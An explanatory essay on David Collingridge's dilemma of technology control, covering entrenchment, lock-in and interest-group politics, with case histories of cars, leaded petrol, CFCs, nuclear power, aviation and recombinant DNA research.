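# The Collingridge Dilemma: When Technologies Can Be Controlled, and What It Means for AI

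## What does the Collingridge dilemma say?

The Collingridge dilemma is an argument about when a society can control a technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and called it the "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, people can still change it cheaply, but they know too little about its effects to know what to change. Once the effects are clear, so much has been built around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma is now a standard reference point in technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely social effects to advise the people who make decisions about it.

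The best-known wording is on page 11 of the book, and *A forensics of wishing* (Nordmann, 2010) quotes it in full. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", Collingridge wrote, and by the time people see the need, change is "expensive, difficult and time consuming". A few pages later is a slightly different version, which opens the discussion in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996). There Collingridge wrote that controlling a technology is "difficult, and not rarely impossible", because in the early stages too little is known about the technology's harm "to warrant controlling its development", and later control is "costly and slow".

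The word "warrant" makes the claim about the early stage milder than saying that people know nothing. Someone may guess correctly about a future harm, but the guess isn't good enough to justify burdening inventors and users who can point to benefits today. The claim about the later stage is also milder than it first sounds, since change that is expensive and slow is still possible.

Both wordings assume that controlling a technology requires someone to know that it does or will do harm, and someone to be able to change it to avoid that harm. Collingridge claims that these conditions tend to hold at different times. The information problem is that people know too little early on, and the power problem is that they lack the means to change the technology later. Expense is only part of the power problem, because by then firms, workers and users also have an interest in keeping things as they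 are. Collingridge called the two problems the "prediction horn" and the "control horn", after the horns of a dilemma, which are its two unwelcome alternatives.

### Collingridge and the arguments of the 1970s

Collingridge worked at the Technology Policy Unit of the University of Aston in Birmingham and was active from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. Parson's law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* traces the dilemma to the experience of the 1960s and 1970s, especially with nuclear power and the main sources of air and water pollution. Many people then saw nuclear power as the leading example of a catastrophic risk that ordinary assessment methods could not handle, and Collingridge thought it showed his dilemma more strongly than any other technology. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a year before his book appeared.

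Governments of the period put their hopes in technology assessment, in which experts would forecast a technology's consequences so that governments could decide about it in advance. Analysts in the United States had taken it up in the 1960s, on subjects such as supersonic transport and pollution. It rarely worked as intended. In Parson's judgment, technology assessment and the related practice of environmental impact assessment mostly drifted towards easier questions or turned into paperwork. If Collingridge was right, even better-run assessments would have been of limited help, because some of the knowledge the assessors wanted did not yet exist.

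Others shared his worry. The winter 1980 issue of the journal Daedalus, *Modern Technology*, included essays on the "social management of technology" and the "technology controversy", along with Langdon Winner's "Do Artifacts Have Politics?". The basic idea was older. Nordmann finds it in a 1963 essay by the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg, who wrote that with technology, the time when people cannot yet ask questions runs into the time when they no longer can.

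Collingridge added a practical and rather political purpose. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, read him as wanting to give more say over the direction of technology to people usually left out of decisions about it, and less to the organisations already invested in it. His later books applied the same concern to nuclear policy, the role of scientific experts and the failures of very large projects.

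### The car in 1908

Collingridge used the car as an example. He argued that in 1908 people could easily have changed its design and how they used it, but nobody could have known what to change because nobody could foresee the air pollution, the lead in petrol, the drain on non-renewable resources or the effects on social life. Some harms are especially hard to foresee because they depend on choices that a technology's makers have not yet made. Petrol companies began selling leaded fuel only in the 1920s, so a critic in 1908 would have had to predict both the additive and the poisoning it would cause.

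People at the time did see harms from dust, though, and complained about them loudly. In May 1906, according to Hansard (1906), the record of debates in the British Parliament, the member for Knutsford asked the government about the damage that dust from passing cars was doing to farmers in Cheshire and other counties. The minister, John Burns, answered that local bodies in Cheshire and elsewhere kept sending him resolutions about it, and that he was passing them to a Royal Commission. By 1912 a journalist writing under the heading *The Dust Nuisance* treated the matter as more or less closed. Road builders had laid dustless surfaces across the country, mostly with money from motor taxes.

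People did exercise a kind of early control, and fairly quickly, over the harm they could see. But they changed the roads rather than the car. The 1912 article said, "The roads must suit the traffic", and compared opponents of the car to King Canute ordering back the tide. A better road surface solved the farmers' problem but also made driving more attractive, and it presumably did nothing to hold back the larger problems that no one was yet discussing.

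Those problems became obvious later, and by then roads were part of what made change hard. ACOLA's *Locked into the car* (2018), a report from Australia's learned academies, describes how mass adoption and the infrastructure that came with it, such as roads, car parks and repair facilities, locked society into the car. Among the consequences it lists are congestion, accidents, sedentary lives and the land given over to vehicles. Anyone can draw up such a list now. Acting on it would mean altering where people live and how they get to work, which is a very different undertaking from altering a machine that few people own. (Even late knowledge has gaps. ACOLA points out that the estimate of yearly gains in small-car fuel efficiency leaves out sport utility vehicles, almost a third of the new cars that Australians bought in 2013.)

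The example also leaves unclear when the early period ends. If a journalist in 1912 already thought it futile to resist the car, then either the period of easy control ended within four years of Collingridge's date or control was never quite as easy as he supposed. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, remark that he is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean.

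### The argument as premises and conclusion

Collingridge called his difficulty a dilemma but never wrote it out as one. Croy, a philosopher whose interest was in teaching software, including early AI tutoring systems, did it for him. In slightly simplified form, his more useful version runs as follows:

1. People who want to control a technology either try to predict its effects early on, or react to the effects as they appear.
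2. If they try to predict, they fail, because early predictions are unreliable.
3. If they react, they fail, because the developed technology has become rigid.
4. Therefore they fail either way.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who accepts the first three statements has to accept the last. Anyone who objects to the dilemma therefore has to show that at least one of the three is false or too strong.

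Croy himself objects to the opening choice between predicting and reacting. He thinks most technologies allow reliable prediction to some degree, which leaves room between the two. Other critics accept the choice but deny that early prediction must fail. Some hope to make it work with Bayesian decision theory, which assigns probabilities to possible outcomes and revises them as evidence comes in. Parson argues that a new machine may cause damage in a familiar way. Chemists, for example, can predict what a new engine's exhaust will do before the engine is widely used.

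The claim that reacting must fail faces a different challenge, because governments have controlled some mature technologies. Collingridge himself set out to make the claim false. He thought that developed technologies are usually rigid, and he wanted people to build them to stay flexible.

Croy also describes the dilemma in stages, with control "not possible" early in a technology's development and "not feasible" late. This fits Collingridge's text less well, since Collingridge describes the early period as the time "when it can be controlled". At that point, people lack a reason to use their control one way rather than another. The version above avoids this problem because it describes what people try to do and why their attempts go wrong.

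Both versions go further than the original. Collingridge wrote that late control is costly and slow, whereas Croy's third statement is that it fails. If the third statement were only that reacting late costs more and takes longer than acting early, and the second only that early predictions are often wrong, the conclusion would be that each approach has serious drawbacks. This weaker conclusion is much harder to refute. Parson takes a similar view. He regards the extreme reading, that adequate control is impossible, as "clearly refuted by historical experience", but considers the tension between knowledge and control real and widespread.

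Liebert and Schmidt identify three assumptions behind the dilemma's premises, concerning time, knowledge and power. The one about power is the easiest to overlook. It is that control is exercised over a technology by outsiders, typically politicians. This largely leaves out the researchers and engineers who make choices while developing the technology, and who may know more at an early stage than a legislature does.

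### How it differs from the pacing problem

Writers on technology policy often mention the dilemma together with the pacing problem, the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs. For example, *What is the Collingridge dilemma*, by the think tank Demos Helsinki, uses the dilemma to explain why the pacing problem is hard to solve. The two interact but have different causes.

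A parliament that could pass any law in an afternoon would have no pacing problem, but it would still face the Collingridge dilemma. In 1908 it would not have known which law to pass about cars, and half a century later it would have faced voters who needed to drive to work. Conversely, even when everyone understands a harm from the beginning, the law may still come late because drafting rules and settling disputes over them take years.

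This second situation is common. Parson describes many cases in which experts understood the pollutants well but regulation still lagged. He writes that "we put millions of dirty cars on the road first" and only afterwards began to clean them up. In such cases, advocates of control tend to lose the first round or two, then win as the harm grows and engineers show that a remedy is affordable. Vested interests cause part of the delay, so these cases involve the power problem as well as slow procedure, but little of the information problem.

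Faster legislation or a better-staffed regulator would help with the pacing problem, but neither would make it possible to predict what a new technology will do, or remove the cost of rebuilding what people have come to depend on. Quick lawmaking could even make matters worse if it locked in a poor early guess. According to Demos Helsinki, early choices harden into regulation, as well as into norms and market positions.

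### What Collingridge concluded from it

Collingridge offered the dilemma as an obstacle to overcome. According to Genus and Stirling, he counted the question of whether we can control our technology among the "most pressing problems of our time", and his book describes several ways of making control easier. Readers can still easily conclude that he had shown control to be hopeless, partly because of the phrase "not rarely impossible". Liebert and Schmidt note that the dilemma can lend support to technological determinism, the view that technologies develop along their own path whatever people want.

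A subtler mistake is to assume that only better foresight can resolve the dilemma. Much of the later literature leans this way. Nordmann describes long-running debates about when to step in, and whether assessment should happen "upstream", "midstream" or "downstream". Genus and Stirling find a similar emphasis in work on responsible innovation, a movement that asks researchers and funders to think about effects and consult the public from the start. Its writers often cite Collingridge, especially on the shortage of early information, but seldom engage with the rest of his argument.

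Collingridge had little faith in prediction. He took from the philosopher Karl Popper the view that people can never prove themselves right and can only find and correct their errors. Croy explains that this means nobody can justify a decision about a new technology beforehand. The usual method for rational choice is to list the possible outcomes, give each a probability and a value, and pick the option with the highest expected gain. With a new technology, the list of outcomes is incomplete, so this method cannot be used. Collingridge called this deciding under ignorance, and he thought that refining probability theory would not solve the problem.

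He therefore turned to the power problem. If mistakes are bound to happen, he argued, people should look for technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply, a property he called corrigibility. (Croy doubts that anyone could identify such a technology without some of the foresight Collingridge rules out.) Nordmann describes the aim as "a kind of ongoing control that keeps the problem from arising". On this view, the people who built the early car needed to leave their successors able to change course, which didn't require forecasting smog or suburbs. It did require knowing what makes a technology rigid.

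## Why does a technology become harder to change as it matures?

Collingridge calls this process entrenchment. As a technology matures, both parts of the power problem grow: change becomes more expensive, and people gain more motive and power to block it.

High costs and organised opposition often occur together, but either can occur alone. Spain built its railways to a different width from France's, which adds to the cost of traffic between the two countries. *Path Dependence*, a survey by the economic historian Puffert, cites estimates that conversion would cost $5 billion. That cost is enough to explain why the Spanish width survives, even if nobody is campaigning for it. By contrast, a limit on how many fish a fleet may catch requires no new equipment, but fishing companies may fight it hard because it cuts their income. Money or patience can overcome a high cost, but an organised opponent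 may resist even a cheap change.

### Collingridge's mechanisms

Technologies become harder to change as they come to depend on one another. Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, compare a technology in this position to a train that can only follow its track. On real railways, track and wheels wear out at different times, so engineers make each replacement fit what is already in use, and the width between the rails stays the same after the original equipment is gone. More than half of the world's railway routes still use the width of a horse-drawn coal tramway near Newcastle, where the engineer George Stephenson happened to have worked.

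Britain's coal wagons were a more expensive case. In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked these "silly little bobtailed carriages", which were far too small for modern traffic but matched the terminals, tracks and shunting yards. Puffert reports another historian's estimate that larger wagons, owned and run by the railways, would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. But a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and many of them belonged to the collieries. The law also required railways to carry the old wagons at set rates or compensate their owners. The small wagons remained in use until the government nationalised both the railways and the mines after the Second World War.

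Mistakes in large-scale technologies take longer to find and cost more to correct. Genus and Stirling list the features Collingridge looked for: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and reliance on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. If a plant takes ten years to build, its owners may order several more before they have any experience of operating the first.

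Heavy capital spending also makes it rational to keep using a worse technology. Suppose that, per unit of output, an existing plant cost 3 to build and costs 6 to run, while a better design would cost 3 to build and 4 to run. Someone starting from nothing would choose the better design because it costs 7 in total rather than 9. But the owner of the old plant cannot recover the 3 already spent, so replacing the plant would cost 7 per unit, while keeping it costs 6. Puffert considers this the least interesting kind of persistence because it ends when the equipment wears out, though that can take decades for power stations.

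Collingridge's "hedging circle" describes how a forecast can help bring about the demand it predicts. Electricity planners expect demand to grow and regard a shortage as a much worse error than a surplus, so they choose a high forecast and build large central power stations to meet it. Customers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, and demand rises towards the forecast. The planners seem to have been right, so they do the same again. Small local generators and energy saving look risky because planners judge them against a level of demand that the power stations helped to create. Comparing the forecast with actual demand doesn't reveal the mistake unless customers fail to use the extra supply, which leaves an obvious surplus.

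Collingridge thought competition between firms or between countries could eliminate alternatives to a technology. When every competitor takes the same future technology for granted, they all work on improving it, and a competitor who stops to explore something else risks falling behind.

Collingridge was also suspicious of experts with ties to the established technology. Large organisations and governments commission much of the expert advice, and he thought it tended to be too optimistic and too narrowly technical. He accepted that scientists could act as advocates, but objected to conditions that protect their claims from criticism, such as unequal funding, secrecy, or a field so small that one authority dominates it, as happened with research on lead in the 1930s.

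### Increasing returns

Economists have explained more precisely how a technology can become hard to replace even when no one defends it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) studied markets in which a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. This may happen because makers learn from experience, or because users benefit from using the same technology as other people.

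In his basic model, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Each buyer's old equipment has just worn out, so they can't wait, and they keep whatever they choose. When neither technology has any users, half of the buyers value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Every earlier user of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for the next buyer.

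A buyer who prefers A values it at 10 + 0.1*a* and B at 8 + 0.1*b*, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of people already using each. Once B leads by more than 20 users, it is worth more even to this buyer. Buyers who prefer B were already choosing it, so every new buyer now adds to B's lead. Economists call this state lock-in.

Until then, the lead goes up and down like a gambler's winnings at coin tossing, and either technology may win. With these numbers the market stays open for a little over 400 buyers on average. Afterwards, winning a buyer back to A takes a subsidy, and the subsidy grows with B's lead:

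| B's lead in users | Subsidy needed by a buyer who prefers A | Subsidy needed by a buyer who prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 5 |
| 50 | 3 | 7 |
| 100 | 8 | 12 |

The total cost grows faster than these figures. Suppose a government pays every newcomer just enough to choose A, and stops when B's lead falls to 20 and the market is open again. Starting from a lead of 30, this costs about 25. Starting from a lead of 100, roughly three times as large, it costs about 480, or about nineteen times as much, because the government has to pay more people and pay each of them more.

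*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the work, discusses what lock-in means for policy. After lock-in, small subsidies have no effect, while sufficiently large ones shift the whole market and drive out the technology that was winning. A government that wants a particular result does best to influence the market at the start, but Arthur acknowledges that a technology's eventual returns may be hard to know. Intervention is therefore cheapest when the government knows least about those returns.

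The market may also settle on the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, all buyers have the same tastes. A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B is worth only 4 at first but gains 0.3. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next buyer, so every buyer chooses A. But after more than 30 adoptions, B would have been worth more than A after the same number.

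Not every technology behaves like this. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first. Two technologies can also share a market indefinitely if the gains from wider use run out.

### How often is lock-in harmful?

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argue that harmful lock-in is much rarer than Arthur's examples suggest. They accept that early choices have lasting effects, and that people sometimes regret choices they couldn't have known were wrong. But they doubt that a market will stay with a worse technology when somebody knows of a better one and switching is worth the cost.

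Liebowitz and Margolis argue that someone who knew which technology was better could make money from that knowledge. In Arthur's example of the neglected technology, 100 successive buyers would gain about 1,500 in total from A and about 1,900 from B. Someone who owned B, perhaps through a patent, could sell it cheaply to the first buyers and recover the loss from later ones. Arthur leaves this out because he assumes that nobody owns either technology. For harmful lock-in to last, some people must know enough to choose correctly but fail to profit from that knowledge, while the buyers know almost nothing beyond their own immediate payoff. Liebowitz and Margolis call these "very restrictive conditions".

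Liebowitz and Margolis use video recorders to test the argument that an early lead can lock in a worse technology. Sony's Betamax came first and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS machines went on sale there in the summer of 1977, could record for longer, and were outselling Betamax within months. Many people believe that Betamax was the better format and lost through an accident of timing, but it lost despite its early lead, to a format that suited buyers better. The QWERTY keyboard, the usual example of lock-in, is also weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies that give the rival Dvorak layout an advantage of 2 to 6 percent. Puffert cites an expert who puts it nearer 10 percent, but agrees that retraining typists would probably cost more than it saved.

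These are good objections to the claim that markets often ignore better technologies available at a reasonable price. They are weaker against Collingridge's argument, which requires only that people make unforeseeable mistakes that are expensive to undo. Liebowitz and Margolis concede that this happens, but deny that it is inefficient "in any meaningful sense", given what people knew at the time. Collingridge could agree and still want technologies that are cheaper to change.

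Their remedy also works best when the benefits of switching go to buyers. The owner of a better video format can charge for better recordings, but the owner of a cleaner engine can't easily charge the people who would breathe the cleaner air unless a law makes polluters pay. The British coal wagons show that even a large gain can go unclaimed for decades when property rights are awkward enough.

### Interests and votes

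The obstacles described so far can stop change even when nobody opposes it. But a growing technology also gives people interests to defend. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, observes that the benefits of an innovation are usually immediate and go to particular people, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread across the public. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why this gives the smaller group, the beneficiaries, an advantage.

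Suppose a safety rule would cost ten firms £1 million each and benefit a million residents by £20 each. The residents would gain £20 million and the firms would lose £10 million, so the rule is worth having. Now suppose a £50,000 lobbying campaign would lower the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points. That reduction is worth £100,000 to a single firm, so the firm would gain by paying for the campaign alone. A campaign that raised the chance by the same amount would be worth only £2 to a single resident, who would do better to hope that someone else takes it up.

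The same sums show why opposition grows as a technology matures. If the industry is still one small firm with £100,000 at stake, the campaign is worth only £10,000 to it, so the firm does not pay for one. But Olson's argument predicts more defeats for the public than actually occur, because people also organise out of anger or principle, and a harm that is small when averaged across the population can be severe for the family of someone it kills.

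Once a technology is popular, its users also resist restrictions on it. A restriction then affects many voters as well as a few firms, and some of those voters may have no alternative left. Norton (2008) points out in *Fighting Traffic*, a history of cars in American cities, that making room for cars made other ways of travelling worse. People who would once have been content with a streetcar came to need a car, and presumably began to vote in drivers' interests.

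Interests can also affect what people believe about a risk. Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters argue in their 1993 essay *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* that wealth, or even the prospect of it, creates political power that people use to promote unlimited exploitation. When the evidence is uncertain, that power favours the optimistic reading. Early in the history of California's sardine fishery, state scientists warned that catches could not keep increasing and recommended an annual quota. The industry opposed the quota and found scientists willing to say that overfishing such a species was virtually impossible, but the fishery later collapsed.

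Fish stocks vary so much from year to year that the early effects of overfishing are hard to see, which makes it easy to stay optimistic. Good years encourage owners to buy more boats. In bad years, with jobs and investments at risk, the industry asks the government for help and usually gets subsidies, which keep the extra boats at sea. Ludwig and colleagues call this a ratchet because investment rises easily in good years and hardly falls afterward.

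This complicates Collingridge's picture of knowledge arriving late but reliably. If those who profit from a technology can keep a question open, the information problem may last long after the power problem has set in. Even settling the question may not be enough. Ludwig and colleagues cite irrigation in dry land, which had ruined soils with salt in ancient Sumer. In 1899 a scientist warned that irrigation planned for California would do the same, and nobody acted on the warning. But their claim that people "inevitably" overexploit resources is too strong, since they also mention record salmon catches in Alaska, after managers had let more fish spawn and ocean conditions had been favourable.

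### How motorists won the American street

Norton's history shows people deliberately working to entrench a technology, and succeeding before most of its infrastructure was built. Other accounts can make entrenchment sound like something that just happens as habits and infrastructure form around a technology.

In the 1910s, most people in American cities thought of the street as a public space for walking, selling, riding streetcars and letting children play, and they saw a fast car as an intruder. Norton (2007) finds in *Street Rivals*, an article drawn from the same research, that the typical state speed limit in cities was ten miles an hour in 1906. Judges usually upheld the right to walk in the road, and juries tended to side with pedestrians after an accident. Probably more than 210,000 Americans died in traffic between 1920 and 1929, and in cities about three-quarters of the dead were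 pedestrians.

Some people wanted cars fitted with governors, devices that would physically prevent them from going too fast. In a survey published in 1926, 318 police chiefs favoured governors and 161 opposed them. Cincinnati came closest to requiring them. Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* recounts that a committee led by a local lawyer announced in June 1922 that it would collect signatures for an ordinance requiring governors that limited every car in the city to 25 miles an hour. The ordinance lost by seven to one in November 1923. A 2009 review of Norton's book on the website Automobile and American Life describes the car interests as recoiling from the Cincinnati attempt and from a fall in sales in 1923 and 1924.

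Car clubs, dealers and manufacturers, who had started to call themselves "motordom", changed their approach in the mid-1920s. Until then they had accepted other people's terms for debating traffic, which were justice for pedestrians and the efficient use of street space. Cars did poorly on both counts, since they killed people and took up a lot of room. Motordom began to speak of freedom instead, which made low speed limits seem oppressive. Motorists also began using "jaywalker", an obscure Midwestern insult, for people who crossed the road where they liked. Using the word shifted some of the blame for accidents from drivers to the pedestrians they hit. By 1930 the American Automobile Association had overtaken the local safety councils as the leader in teaching road safety to schoolchildren.

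By 1930, most people agreed, some of them grudgingly, that streets were mainly for motor traffic. Most city families still didn't own a car, and the main period of urban highway building had yet to begin, so the cost of rebuilding cities can't explain why people changed their minds. Norton argues that once people accepted the new purpose of the street, they looked for solutions that fitted it, such as wider roads and stricter control of pedestrians.

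Other historians put more weight on the public's wishes. Scott Bottles, writing about Los Angeles, concluded that people chose cars over mass transport. The Cincinnati vote fits either view, since a lopsided result may reflect good campaigning, a real dislike of governors, or both. Norton's evidence best supports the narrower claim that organised groups set out to change what people thought a street was for, and that their view prevailed.

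The story also shows that an entrenched practice can be displaced. Custom, the courts and much of the police supported the older use of the street, yet it lost its place in about fifteen years. From the 1960s, engineers and governments began to question the priority given to motorists, although by then they also had highways to deal with.

### What to look for

Each of these mechanisms leaves traces that an observer could check while a technology is still spreading.

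| Mechanism | Observable sign |
|---|---|
| Dependence between technologies | Altering one part requires several separate owners to alter theirs at the same time |
| Large scale and heavy capital | Owners spend most of the money before first use, and order more units before the first has run for long |
| Hedging circle | Suppliers build ahead of demand, then promote extra use to fill the capacity |
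| Narrowing competition | Rivals compete on the same few measures of performance, and spending on other designs falls |
| Dependent experts | Most specialists work for or receive money from the industry, and outsiders can't examine the data |
| Increasing returns | New users choose the leading product while saying they would prefer another if it were as widely used |
| Concentrated interests | A few firms pay for most of the opposition to a rule |
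| Users as a constituency | Users form associations, and politicians promise not to inconvenience them |
| Optimistic reading of uncertainty | Regulators repeatedly settle on limits at the lenient end of the scientific advice, then have to tighten them |
| Redefinition of the problem | New words appear that shift blame from the technology to the people it harms |

Comparing what a change would cost with how hard people fight it helps distinguish high cost from organised resistance. If engineers consider a change cheap and an industry spends heavily to stop it, the obstacle is mostly the industry's power. If nearly everyone wants a change and it still doesn't happen, as with railway track widths, the obstacle is mostly cost and coordination. A lack of argument is harder to interpret, because people may have stopped thinking of the question as open. In 1923 the residents of Cincinnati were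 openly arguing about whether cars should be able to go faster than 25 miles an hour. A few decades later there was much less argument, because few people still thought there was anything to decide.

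## Did past technologies follow the pattern?

The car is a weak test of the Collingridge dilemma, because Collingridge already knew its history when he built the argument. A better test includes technologies that people controlled early and some that never did the harm people feared. The table gives two dates for each of seven technologies. The first clear warning is the earliest one that named the harm or the hazard behind it, and the first effective control is the earliest measure that probably made a difference. Both dates involve some judgement.

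| Technology | First clear warning | First effective control | End point | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | US limits issued in 1973 and upheld in 1976 | Last country stopped sales in 2021 | Power, which also delayed knowledge |
| CFCs, used in spray cans and refrigerators | 1974 | US ban on most spray-can uses in 1978, world treaty in 1987 | Phase-out deadlines of 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere | Knowledge until 1974, then power |
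| Civil nuclear power | 1896, for radiation injuries | US licensing law of 1954 | None yet, especially for waste | Knowledge of rare accidents |
| Civil aviation | 1908, the first passenger death | US licensing law of 1926 | None, since regulators keep revising the rules | Neither for long |
| Recombinant DNA research | 1973 | Voluntary pause in 1974 | Funders relaxed the rules from the late 1970s | Knowledge |
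| Digital home recording | 1980s | US law of 1992, briefly | Computers had overtaken the law by 1999 | Knowledge |
| Social media | About 2011 | Unproven; Australian age limit since December 2025 | Open | Both |

None of the seven technologies fits the dilemma perfectly. CFCs come closest to its claim that harms are hard to foresee early on, and leaded petrol comes closest to its claim that a technology is hard to change once it is established.

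### Leaded petrol

Oil companies put lead in petrol because it stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites too early. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, gives a detailed history. Herbert Needleman was not a neutral historian, as the industry attacked him over his own research on lead and children's intelligence. In 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air on busy streets. When the head of the service asked General Motors about this, Thomas Midgley, the company's chief chemist, replied that GM had considered the question very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

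Leaded petrol would have been fairly easy to stop in 1925. After at least eleven workers died at plants making the lead additive, New York State banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the manufacturer, the Ethyl Corporation, suspended sales while a government committee looked into the risk. That month, Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, more or less described Collingridge's dilemma 55 years before Collingridge did. He told a conference that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public or the government noticed.

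The committee spent seven months studying 252 garage workers, drivers and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that wider use might produce different results and urged the government to keep investigating. The government never did, and for the next 40 years the companies paid for all the research on the additive. The information problem was real in 1926, but it lasted for decades mainly because nobody without a stake in the product paid for studies.

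The leading authority in those decades was Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who ran a laboratory founded by the industry. He compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that the body normally contains some lead, which is harmless at such levels. Critics objected that everyone in the plant was breathing the fumes. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City and found lead in them too. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson pointed out that lead had already spread almost everywhere, so a typical level was not a natural one. He and his colleagues estimated that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors.

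Better arguments against leaded petrol helped end its use, but so did a change in General Motors' commercial interests. The company sold its interest in Ethyl in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that it would fit catalytic converters to meet a new clean-air law. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so the largest carmaker now needed unleaded fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction in the lead content of petrol in 1973, and the lead companies sued but eventually lost. Control took half a century to arrive but then worked quickly. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in American petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent.

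Cost does not seem to explain the delay. In Navy tests in 1933, petrol containing 20 percent alcohol performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol, but no one published the report. An alcohol blend that went on sale a few years later cost dealers only a penny more to handle. Other countries took much longer than the United States to stop using leaded petrol. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) reports that 117 countries still used it in 2002 and that Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021.

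### CFCs

Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers welcomed because they neither burn nor poison people. They would have passed every safety test in use in the 1930s. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine there, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The delay was purely an information problem. No one had suppressed a warning, because no one knew of the danger until CFCs had been in use for more than 40 years.

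The power problem was milder for CFCs than for leaded petrol. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting CFC production, in 1987. The treaty came 13 years after the discovery that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, whereas the American limits on leaded petrol came 51 years after the first warning. Governments had few firms to regulate because a fairly small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs. Makers of spray cans could also switch to other propellants at little cost, but refrigeration needed new chemicals, which the CFC companies had little reason to develop until they expected regulation.

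In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson cites progress on CFC substitutes as an example of how opposition weakens once engineers show that a remedy is affordable. The treaty also allowed for correction, since its members could tighten the limits as evidence and substitutes improved. Correction proved necessary because some of the replacement chemicals spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members agreed to cut those as well.

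### Nuclear power and aviation

Collingridge thought nuclear power was the strongest example of his dilemma, but Parson counts it as a success, along with civil aviation. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. The projected number of public deaths from radiation after the 2011 Fukushima accident also rounds to zero, although the evacuation killed about fifty ill and elderly people. The 1986 Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterward, and the United Nations projects about 4,000 later deaths from cancer.

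Parson imagines replacing every American coal plant with Soviet reactors run by Soviet operators, and suffering three Chernobyls a year. He writes that this would still save thousands of lives, but his figures imply about 1,100 a year, since the reactors would kill about 12,100 people annually and coal pollution killed 13,200 in 2010. An earlier United Nations estimate put Chernobyl's toll at 10,000, and with that number the reactors would kill more than twice as many people as coal. One Chernobyl a year would kill fewer people than coal on either estimate.

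Engineers can't fully calculate how a complex system will fail, and bad accidents are too rare to teach them much, so better foresight doesn't explain this record. Engineers compensated by adding layers of protection to keep one failure from leading to the next. It helped that a few competent organisations ran the equipment, and that hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules in principle. Aviation had a further advantage because crashes are obvious and aircraft designs are standardised, so what investigators learn from one accident applies to every aircraft of the same type. Reactor designers in the 1950s already knew that radiation was harmful. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of case histories, dates the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896.

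But a low death toll answers only part of Collingridge's complaint, because he also cared whether a country could reverse a decision at low cost. The American record on this is mixed. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that by late 1975, well before Three Mile Island, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than planners had forecast. Utilities were able to drop reactors that existed mostly on paper, but Parson considers the waste from reactors already running, together with the diversion of nuclear material into weapons, the most serious risk still unresolved.

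### Pausing research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a modified microbe might escape and spread. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments, and they largely did. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter laboratory precautions for experiments that seemed riskier. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later, when the feared accidents had not happened.

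The scientists could not estimate the danger, but they controlled the work anyway. Parson says they could do this because public agencies paid for most of the research and the researchers belonged to a small, well-connected community. The pause also caused little disruption, since no industry yet depended on the technique. He hesitates to call it a success, because a good outcome can't show whether the experts assessed the risk well or the assessment was a kind of ceremony and everyone was lucky. He takes the same view of the fear that new particle colliders might set off a reaction that destroyed the Earth. Nobody needed to pause those experiments because the machines were still under construction.

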